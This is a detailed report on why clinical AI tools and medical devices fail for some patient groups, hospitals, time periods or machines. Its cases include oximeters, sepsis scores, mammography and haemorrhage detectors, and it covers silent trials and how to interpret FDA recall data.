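In the study of 34 oximeters, 22 met the 2013 accuracy limit, but only one met the stricter criteria that the researchers expected from the FDA. That result was for groups of 24 people, and more devices passed with larger groups. For 18 of the devices, whether they passed could depend on which volunteers were chosen, which is a good argument for the FDA's larger sample.

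The limit may still be too loose at high oxygen levels. All five models that Martin and colleagues tested had average differences of 1.5 points or less, yet at the 94% threshold each missed low oxygen at least 2.3 times as often in patients with darker skin. These intensive care patients are not comparable with healthy volunteers, but a device could plausibly meet the draft's limit and still leave a large gap in missed cases. A manufacturer could check for this gap by also reporting the miss rate at the thresholds clinicians use.

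The draft is not yet final, and the 2013 recommendation stands until it is. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the draft only as "under construction". Taylor reported that in October 2026 the agency made finalising it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA has also proposed a public list of oximeters that perform comparably across skin tones, and a 30-day review for existing products whose manufacturers can show comparable performance without changing the device. The guidance would still not cover oximeters sold as wellness products.

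Some manufacturers have acted before the final version. Medtronic has announced clearance of a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Philips obtained clearance for a new sensor in July 2026, and *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives its error as 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". That is well under 3%, but a hospital cannot tell from a single figure how much the error differs between skin-tone groups.

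### DermaSensor

DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps primary care doctors decide whether a suspicious skin lesion needs further investigation. It shines light into the lesion, measures how the light scatters back, and classifies the pattern with a machine-learning model. The FDA authorised it through its De Novo pathway in January 2024 for patients aged 40 and over. In the main trial at 22 centres, it flagged 96% of 224 skin cancers.

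The premarket studies provided much less evidence on darker skin. Melanoma is more than 20 times as common in White Americans as in Black Americans, so a trial that enrolls patients as they arrive will include very few melanomas in dark skin. The FDA therefore required the company to do more testing after release in patients who represent the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

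This case differs from the oximeters because the device was authorised with an acknowledged lack of evidence rather than a measured failure. There is still good reason to check, since the device works by measuring light and skin pigment absorbs light.

A premarket test would have had to recruit patients with darker skin deliberately, at many clinics. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the calculation for ruling out a gap requires about 108 cancers to show that sensitivity is above 80%. That is nearly half as many as the whole trial contained, and all of them would have to come from the patients in whom skin cancer is rarest. DermaSensor's maker cannot search hospital archives for rare cases, as the developer of a CT tool can, because the doctor has to take the reading on living skin before anyone removes the lesion.

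The FDA could reasonably decide that waiting for such a study would deny a useful device to most patients. That decision disadvantages patients with darker skin, whose doctors have to use the device before its accuracy in them is well established. A reassuring result deserves less weight in these patients until the follow-up study has measured that accuracy.

### The care-management score

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They choose these patients with commercial software that scores everyone on past insurance claims. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling the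 others above the 55th.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with 26% more chronic conditions around the threshold for automatic enrolment. Giving equally sick patients equal access would have raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input, and it accurately predicted each patient's costs for the following year, which was the task its developer had set. Cost is a convenient target because every insurer records it. But Black patients had lower costs at a given level of illness, partly because they had poorer access to care. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

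A larger sample would not have exposed this. The researchers had 2013 to 2015 records for about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 White patients, and predicted costs agreed well with actual costs in both groups. A developer could have validated the score against cost in subgroups large enough to give reliable results, found it well calibrated in each, and released it in good faith.

The test for this problem compares a direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, between groups of patients with the same score. It doesn't require new patients or access to the model's code, so a hospital could have run it as easily as the developer. The score had been in use for years before the researchers published the comparison.

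Working with the manufacturer, they kept the same kind of input data but changed the target to a combination of cost and health. The excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%, which supports their explanation.

Other prediction targets can go wrong in the same way. For example, a model trained to predict which patients receive a diagnosis will learn to predict no diagnosis for patients whose disease doctors tend to miss. Developers should check whether the recorded outcome means the same thing in every subgroup before they split results by subgroup.

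### Chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained image models on about 700,000 chest X-rays in three public collections from US hospitals. These research models, which had not been released for patient care, predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease, among other things.

The researchers measured how often a model labelled a sick patient healthy, which in triage would send the scan to the back of the queue. This happened more often to women, to patients under 20, to Black and Hispanic patients, and to patients insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The rate was even higher for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

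The image collections already included patients' age and sex, and some also included race or insurance. Researchers had been using these images for several years and could have split the results by group without any extra scans. The failures were missed mainly because most studies reported only one overall figure for each disease, rather than because the groups were small.

Some of the measured gap may come from the data. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that label errors and differences in the groups' make-up could produce a similar pattern. A developer who finds such a gap should therefore have radiologists reread a sample of scans from each group before trying to fix the model.

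Fixing the model is also difficult, because a correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. An image model can infer a patient's race, age and sex from an X-ray and use them as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found larger performance gaps between groups in models that encoded more of this information. They then tested several training methods that suppress the shortcuts. These methods reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. At other hospitals, the improvement often disappeared, and the model that had been fairest at the original hospitals frequently lost that position.

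A subgroup test on held-out patients from the training hospitals would have caught the original failure, but the repaired model would also have passed it, even though the repair did not last. A stronger premarket test repeats the subgroup comparison at several outside hospitals, before and after the repair.

Newer models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that are trained on X-rays paired with written reports and can match radiologists overall. Compared with radiologists, the models missed disease more often in marginalised groups, and the gap was larger among Black women.

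### Mammography

Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite error, false alarms. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies*, they ran a commercial tool on three-dimensional mammograms from 4,855 women without cancer. The tool gives one score for how suspicious the scan looks and another for the woman's risk of cancer over the next year.

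The Duke University researchers chose the sample so that White, Black, Asian and Hispanic women were well represented. The tool wrongly marked about 17% of scans as suspicious. The odds of a false positive were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Compared with women aged 51–60, the odds were 1.9 times as high at ages 71–80 and 0.6 times as high at ages 41–50. For the risk score, the odds of a false positive were 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for those with fatty breasts.

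The scans dated from 2016 to 2019, and the tool was already on sale when the results appeared. The developer could have done the same study before release. The study needed only women without cancer, who make up more than 99% of a screening population. If the rate is 16% in White women and the odds are 1.5 times as high in Black women, the rate in Black women is about 22%. Detecting that difference takes about 625 women in each group, and a single large screening centre could supply them from its archive.

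The study included no cancers, so it cannot show whether the tool also detects more of them in the groups with more false alarms. If it does, a lower threshold for those women would explain both results, and raising it would reduce false alarms but cause more missed cancers. A complete premarket test would report both sensitivity and false positives for each group.

Newer evidence on AI in mammography is more encouraging overall. In a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists supported by AI detected 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false positives. The trial used a different product, and radiologists made the final decision. It did not record race, so the largest question from Duke remains unanswered.

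### Brain haemorrhage detection

Aidoc, an Israeli company, obtained FDA clearance in 2018 for a tool that flags possible haemorrhages on head CT, much like the one in the hypothetical hospital. Voter and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested it on 3,605 consecutive emergency scans from the second half of 2019, all of which a neuroradiologist had read. Health Imaging's *Algorithm’s ‘unexpected’ weakness raises larger concerns about AI’s potential in broader populations* reports that the tool detected 92.3% of the 349 haemorrhages and that 81.3% of its flags were correct. Both figures were lower than in earlier studies.

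The tool did worse in patients who had previously had brain surgery, and its performance also varied with the type and number of haemorrhages. Surgery changes how the skull and brain look, so these patients are an obvious subgroup in hindsight. But a developer who tests only the usual subgroups of age, sex and race will miss them.

A newer and much larger evaluation, *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025), found that the model's performance varied widely with the size and age of the bleed. It covered a year of scans at Emory University, 48,208 after exclusions, with 3,136 haemorrhages. The model detected 81.5% of the haemorrhages, compared with 93.6% in its FDA clearance data.

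| Haemorrhages at Emory | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| Acute (recent) | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic (old) | 66.8% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

The overall sensitivity figure is uncertain because nobody reread most of the scans. Instead, a language model, GPT-4o, extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. In a check on 100 cases, it correctly classified 97% of reports without a haemorrhage. About 45,000 scans had no haemorrhage, so if GPT-4o mislabelled 1% of them, it would have added about 450 false haemorrhages to the count. The detection tool would rightly have left nearly all of these scans unflagged, but the study would have counted them as misses. Removing them would raise the measured sensitivity to about 95%.

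The differences between types of bleed are easier to believe than the overall level, because small bleeds occupy fewer pixels and older blood looks more like the surrounding brain on CT. Labelling errors could affect these differences too, but Voter and colleagues, who relied on a radiologist's reading of each scan, also found that the type of haemorrhage mattered. Chavoshi and colleagues excluded postoperative haemorrhages from the Emory study, so it cannot confirm Voter and colleagues' result on surgery.

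Missing an old, stable bleed may do less harm than missing a fresh one. Missing a small bleed is more worrying, because a small fresh bleed can grow and radiologists are also more likely to overlook it. A tool that mainly detects large bleeds gives radiologists little help with these.

A premarket test of ordinary size could have found the gap in sensitivity between small and large bleeds. By the formula for comparing two groups, detecting a difference between 75.2% and 95.9% takes about 45 haemorrhages in each group. A test set with 100 haemorrhages might contain enough if the developer recorded the size of each one and deliberately included small ones. To test performance in patients who had earlier surgery, the developer would need to search the archive for them and measure false flags as well as misses, since scars and implants could cause either.

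A developer who leaves postoperative scans out of the test because they are difficult should also leave them out of the tool's intended use. Otherwise the hospital will run the tool on every head CT, including postoperative scans, on which nobody has measured its performance.

### The six cases compared

| Tool | Who was affected | Size of the gap | Time in use | Main cause | Test that would have shown it |
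|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeters | Patients with darker skin | Hidden low oxygen in 11.7% of readings from Black patients, 3.6% from White patients | Since the 1980s; large hospital comparison in 2020 | Too few patients, pooled with the rest | Enough volunteers in each skin-tone group, with a limit on the gap |
| DermaSensor | Possibly patients with darker skin | Not established at authorisation | Since 2024 | Too few patients | Deliberate recruitment of cancers in darker skin |
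| Care-management score | Black patients | 26% more chronic conditions at the same high score | Years before the 2019 study | Badly chosen target | Comparison of health, instead of cost, at equal scores |
| Chest X-ray models | Women, under-20s, Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients | More sick patients labelled healthy | Research models only | Subgroups not separated | Miss rates by group, at outside hospitals too |
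| Mammography tool | Black women, older women, women with very dense breasts | Odds of a false positive 1.5 to 2.8 times as high | Already on sale by 2024 | Subgroups not separated in public results | False positives by group in cancer-free women |
| Haemorrhage detectors | Patients with earlier brain surgery, small or old bleeds | 75.2% sensitivity for small bleeds, 95.9% for large | Aidoc's tool since 2018 | Subgroups nobody named | Sensitivity by size and age of bleed, and both errors after surgery |

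## Failures tied to the hospital, the date and the way a tool is used

Better subgroup testing would have exposed most of the failures described so far. Other failures have causes that are absent when the developer tests the tool, such as one hospital's way of ordering blood tests, a disease that appears a year later or a software update on an X-ray machine. A larger premarket sample would not expose these failures. A hospital can look for some of them in a silent trial, but the rest appear only once clinicians are using the tool.

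### The hospital: Epic's sepsis score

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own patients and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They took the scores for 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6 out of 100.

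| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its flags were correct. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the patients an alert could have helped most. Its area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

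Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases and leave the area under the curve unchanged.

Part of the gap comes from how the two sides defined sepsis. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's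 analysis was not wrong, but that its model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. This fault resembles the badly chosen target of the care-management score, and Epic could have found it before release.

The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's measured performance. In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one set of scores from the second version of the model against three standard definitions. The area under the curve was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 with the one most common in research (Sepsis-3) and 0.85 with the CDC's. The share of patients who counted as having sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. A hospital therefore cannot compare its result with the developer's figure unless both use the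 same definition.

The hospital still affects a sepsis model's performance when the definition of sepsis is fixed. In their 2026 evaluation of the model's second version, Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition at all four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% of cases | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
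|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 60% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did better at the two systems where more sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is more complicated and harder to predict. Local testing routines also matter, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without having had one, compared with 10% at Emory. The study excluded these patients, for whom the model gave no reliable warning, so the figures in the table somewhat overstate its performance, especially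 at Michigan.

Epic's own tests of the second version gave 0.83 to 0.86, within the range that the four health systems saw. Those results were reasonable as an average, but Michigan could not have predicted from them that it would be at the bottom of the range. The second version outperformed the first at every site, yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

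### The date: COVID-19 and changes to records

No premarket test in 2019 could have included patients with COVID-19. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the sepsis model at hospitals in four health systems as the pandemic arrived. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

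| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14.4%, compared with the actual 20.5%. The other six points came from 410 additional alerts a day.

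The University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

Changes in record-keeping can cause similar damage that is harder to notice. US hospitals replaced their system of diagnosis codes in October 2015. A model that relied on the old codes would have found none in new records unless someone had translated the codes. Missing data can also make patients look healthier than they are. The model that Dutta and colleagues studied treats a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air. If an upgrade to the record system moved that entry to a new field, patients on ventilators would appear to be breathing without help, and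 their risk scores would probably fall without any error message.

Some declines in performance are gradual. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of how errors in clinical AI reach patients, cites a model used across the Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time as false positives increased.

### The equipment: mammography

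A clear example of a tool failing on unfamiliar equipment comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial tool that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 55,916 screens that the local service had taken between 2016 and 2019. Mia ranked the scans well, with an area under the curve of 0.95 for cancers that screening had found. But at the threshold the supplier had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Mia's training data included images from the same manufacturer's machines, but nobody had evaluated the tool on the machine model the service used.

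The supplier then used a sample of local scans to set a higher threshold. This revealed a second problem. The tool's recall rate had jumped at a different date on each of four X-ray machines, and the dates matched a software upgrade to the machines. Before the upgrade, the tool would have recalled 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month, and afterwards 23.8% to 38.6%. Mia itself had not changed, and the radiologists' recall rate hardly moved. A change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation, since the four machines received the upgrade at different times.

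Using separate thresholds for the old and new software lowered the tool's overall recall rate to 13.0%. It would have caught 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first human reader. The supplier could have tested Mia on this model of machine before selling it to the service, but not with the upgrade, which did not yet exist.

The same failure could happen at other hospitals, because mammography machines are set up in many different ways. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 machines across the UK in 2023 and early 2024. There were seven models of machine, and each model ran between two and seven versions of its software. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and each unit used different image processing. The manufacturer had apparently customised the processing for one centre. On Siemens machines,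 the X-ray dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. The auditors did not run any AI on the images, so it is unclear how many of these differences would change a tool's scores.

A newer tool's recall rate differed between scanner models. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on scans from 115,973 women. The system would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one.

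### The use: stroke alerts and deference to wrong output

In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain, a kind of tool it had first authorised in 2018. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warned that providers might not know the software is only for triage. An alert moves a scan up the queue, but a scan without an alert may still show a blockage, and a radiologist still has to read every scan. The FDA added that the software may not cover every artery.

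In an FDA-funded study, Kunst et al. (2023) tested two AI products for detecting blocked arteries, each at a different US hospital. At one hospital, sensitivity was 90.7% for blockages in the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, the largest vessels involved. Sensitivity fell to 76.4% when the next, smaller segment of the middle cerebral artery was included, and to 59.4% across all the vessels in the study. The manufacturer had reported 87.8% without specifying the vessels. This product also returned no result for 20 of the 642 cases. The product at the second hospital detected 59.9% of blockages across all the vessels.

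Before release, the developers could have measured sensitivity by vessel, just as a haemorrhage detector's developer could have measured it by size of bleed, but they could not have measured how stroke teams would respond to a scan without an alert. The American College of Radiology (2023) notes that doctors often see the result on a phone, in an app from the same manufacturer, with little or no warning that the result is only for triage. A missing alert delays care only slightly if a radiologist reads the scan soon afterwards, but the patient may not get treatment at all if the stroke team takes the missing alert as a negative diagnosis.

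*CATalyze-AI* examined a stroke network in which smaller hospitals transfer patients to a larger one. Of 54 patients whose CT angiogram the software rated as unlikely to show a blockage, 14 (26%) went on to have the clot removed through a catheter. A team that relied on the software's rating could have left those patients untreated.

Clinicians follow wrong AI output even when they have the information to correct it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses with the help of AI. When the researchers made the AI systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them an image-based explanation of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this fall.

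A controlled study like this can establish that deference happens, but the effect may be larger or smaller in a real clinic, because clinicians there have other information and less time. The same review cites evidence from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers judged a language model's advice to be actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. In 67 of those visits, the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. However, a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious harm to the tool.

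A premarket study can measure how much clinicians defer to a tool by showing them some deliberately wrong output, but it cannot predict how much they will defer after a year of mostly correct alerts on a busy ward.

### How to run a silent trial

A silent trial is the first time the tool is tested with the hospital's own patients, machines and records all at once. Clinicians do not see the output, so a mistake cannot affect care. The hypothetical hospital with 5,000 head CT scans a year illustrates the main decisions.

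**Trial length and sample size.** The trial's length depends on how many patients have the condition. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five points either way, the hospital needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 haemorrhages. At 500 a year, that takes a little over three months. Running the tool on archived scans would be faster but would not test the live connection.

A model's performance can also change with the season. Dutta and colleagues ran their sepsis model silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals and found no drift from week to week. Their trial lasted from mid-March to the end of August, so it missed most of the winter, when respiratory infections are most common.

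**Data feeds.** In the first days of use, the hospital should check that every eligible scan reaches the tool and produces a result. For a risk score, staff should also compare the values and times the model received with those in the patient's record. A test on old records may treat a blood result as available when a nurse drew the sample, but the live model receives it only after the laboratory has processed the sample. Dutta and colleagues checked their data queries and sepsis labels against 35 randomly chosen records. A check of that size will catch an error that affects many records but can miss a rarer one. Even if all 35 records are correct, as many as 8% of the rest could be wrong.

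**Local thresholds.** A hospital can choose a threshold that gives it a manageable number of alerts. It should then test that threshold on later patients, because the data used to choose a threshold overstate its performance. One threshold may not suit every department. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed sepsis cases against false alarms was a score of 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases.

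**Subgroup results.** Three months of scans would include only about 17 haemorrhages in patients over 85, too few to detect a ten-point gap in sensitivity. The hospital should still report the result with its confidence interval, since a very large failure might show up even in so few cases. It should also pool the result with those from other hospitals that use the same tool.

**Stopping rules.** Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend deciding before the trial which results require action, who is responsible and what they will do. For the haemorrhage tool, the rules might look like this:

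| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 2% of eligible scans in a week return no output | Stop, repair the connection and restart the count |
| More than 20% of scans flagged over two weeks (13.5% expected) | Check the threshold and the scanner settings |
| Lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity above 80% | Consider going live |
| Lower end of the interval at or below 80% | Extend the trial or reject the tool |

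The limits are illustrative, but whether they are sensible can be checked with arithmetic. With about 192 scans in two weeks, the flag rate would exceed 20% by chance less than 1% of the time. With 139 cases, a tool that really detects 90% of haemorrhages has about a 90% chance of clearing the 80% floor.

The hospital also needs a rule for scans that the silent tool flags but the radiologist has cleared. Some will show a haemorrhage that the radiologist missed, so someone outside the treating team should review them promptly.

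### A silent trial in London breast screening

Kelly and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, ran the company's mammography system silently at 12 sites of two London screening services for about eight weeks in the winter of 2023–24. Screening detected cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women in the trial. The team had set the initial threshold for each service using scans from around 2016, and they reviewed it after about two weeks.

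The review relied mainly on recall rates because it was too early to know which women had cancer. The team's rule was that the AI should recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader, and should not raise the number of cases needing a further opinion to more than 2.5 times the usual level.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader, initial period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
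| AI, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, later period | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The adjusted threshold met the two-point target at one service, but at the other the AI still recalled over five percentage points more women than the first human reader. The system ranked scans as well as it had in the older data (the area under the curve was 0.98 both times), so checking that measure alone would have missed the problem. The team attributed the shift to newer X-ray machines and changes in which women attended and how radiologists read scans. Without the silent trial, the services would have discovered the problem after the AI had unnecessarily recommended recalling hundreds of healthy women.

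The trial was too small to show whether the system worked equally well in every subgroup. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each subgroup would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. A subgroup with 12% of the women would have contributed about nine, and reaching 150 at that rate would take more than two and a half years at the same 12 sites. A longer trial at a single service would not solve this either. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran Mia silently for eight months in South Birmingham, where radiologists recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer.

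A silent trial is therefore good at finding a wrong threshold, a broken data feed or a poor match between the tool and the hospital's patients and equipment, but its results apply only to the conditions it ran under. If the London services had gone live in February 2024 and upgraded their X-ray machines in March, the new threshold might have been wrong within a month.

A silent trial also cannot show how clinicians will react, because they never see the output. Once they see it, they may ignore correct alerts or follow wrong ones. Treating flagged patients may also change the outcomes that the hospital uses to check the tool. Even useful output may make no difference to care. In the CATalyze-AI study, doctors could see the results but did not decide on transfers any faster.

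## What recall records show

Outside researchers found most of the failures described so far. If manufacturers were also finding and correcting such failures, the corrections should appear in the FDA's recall database. Four studies published between July 2025 and June 2026 matched that database to the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. By their counts, manufacturers had recalled about one device in 20, mostly for ordinary software or hardware faults. In the one study that lists the recall reasons for each device, one entry mentions low sensitivity and none mentions a particular group of patients.

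### How to read a recall record

The database goes back to November 2002. According to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), each record gives the product, the manufacturer, the number of devices on the market, the reason for the recall and what the manufacturer did about it. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls, though the FDA can order one if a firm neglects a danger to health. If a firm removes or changes a product over a problem too minor for the FDA to take legal action, this is called a market withdrawal and does not count as a recall.

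The FDA grades recalls by how dangerous the fault is. These grades are separate from the risk classes for devices. According to RecallCheck, a website that republishes recall notices, Class I means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means that any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is a remote possibility. Class III means that harm is unlikely.

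Each recall record has one entry for the manufacturer's reason and another for the "FDA determined cause". The firm writes the reason in its own words, while the cause is a category from a fixed list. In a 2026 FDA record, for example, the reason is that a device with an ultraviolet sensor was calculating its output with the wrong sensor setting, and the cause is "Software Design Change". Despite its label, the cause comes mainly from the manufacturer. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, explain that the firm's own quality system produces the analysis and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense.

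One recall can also cover several devices. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Senographe Pristina, Pristina Serena, and Pristina Serena 3D* (2025) has one recall number and three 510(k) clearances, all for mammography systems. A study would count this as one recall if it counted recall numbers, but as up to three if it counted each pairing of a recall number with a cleared device.

### Why the counts differ

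*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used the second method and reported the highest total of the four studies.

| Study | Devices examined | Recalls up to | Devices with a recall | Recalls counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, July 2025 | 878, all 510(k), authorised by March 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | 162 |
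| Lee and colleagues, August 2025 | 950 | November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Lin and colleagues, September 2025 | 691, cleared by July 2023 | November 2024 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues, June 2026 | 903, authorised by August 2024 | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | One per device |

The studies started from different versions of the FDA's list and matched it to recalls in different ways. Lin and colleagues linked the two by submission number. Chen and colleagues downloaded recalls from openFDA, the agency's public data service, and excluded devices authorized through De Novo or premarket approval. Ren and colleagues used the recalls in a dataset that Windecker's team had published.

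These choices affect the recall count more than the extra devices do. Lee's list had 259 more devices than Lin's, and 20 more devices with a recall. If all 20 were among the 259 newer devices, firms would have recalled 7.7% of those within about 16 months of clearance. Lee's estimate for the first year is 3.4%, so Lee's matching probably picked up recalls that Lin's missed. Lin and colleagues also report inconsistent totals, with 113 recalls in their results, 111 in their discussion, and 112 across the rows of their table.

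All of these rates are below the usual rate for devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives a recall rate of 11.4% for 45,182 devices from specialties other than plastic surgery that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023. But AI-enabled devices are newer on average, and many have had only a year or two for faults to come to light.

A few products account for a large share of the recalls. Lee's 60 devices averaged three recalls each, with a standard deviation of 4.3. In Lin's data, one product, apparently a radiotherapy system, had 27 of the 113 recalls, and the five most recalled products had 61. A statement such as "75% of recalls involved software" therefore describes a handful of complicated machines more than the typical AI-enabled device.

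Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) began within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The share of devices recalled that early was much smaller. Allowing for how long each device had been on the market, they estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

The 43% is also higher because so many of the devices are new. A device cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by November of that year, so a list with many recent devices will show mostly early recalls even if the risk is the same every year. Ren's median of 458 days from authorisation to recall has the same problem, because later recalls of the newer devices had not happened yet. Half of the recalls in that study came between 263 and 1,092 days after authorisation.

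Many recalls stay open for a long time. When Lee's study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### Whether weak clinical evidence leads to recalls

Lee and colleagues grouped devices by the clinical validation reported in the FDA's public summary, which was either none, a test on existing data or a prospective trial. After adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, the senior author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

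Ren's raw figures look similar, but they also show a larger difference between types of product:

| Devices | Number | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information on a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

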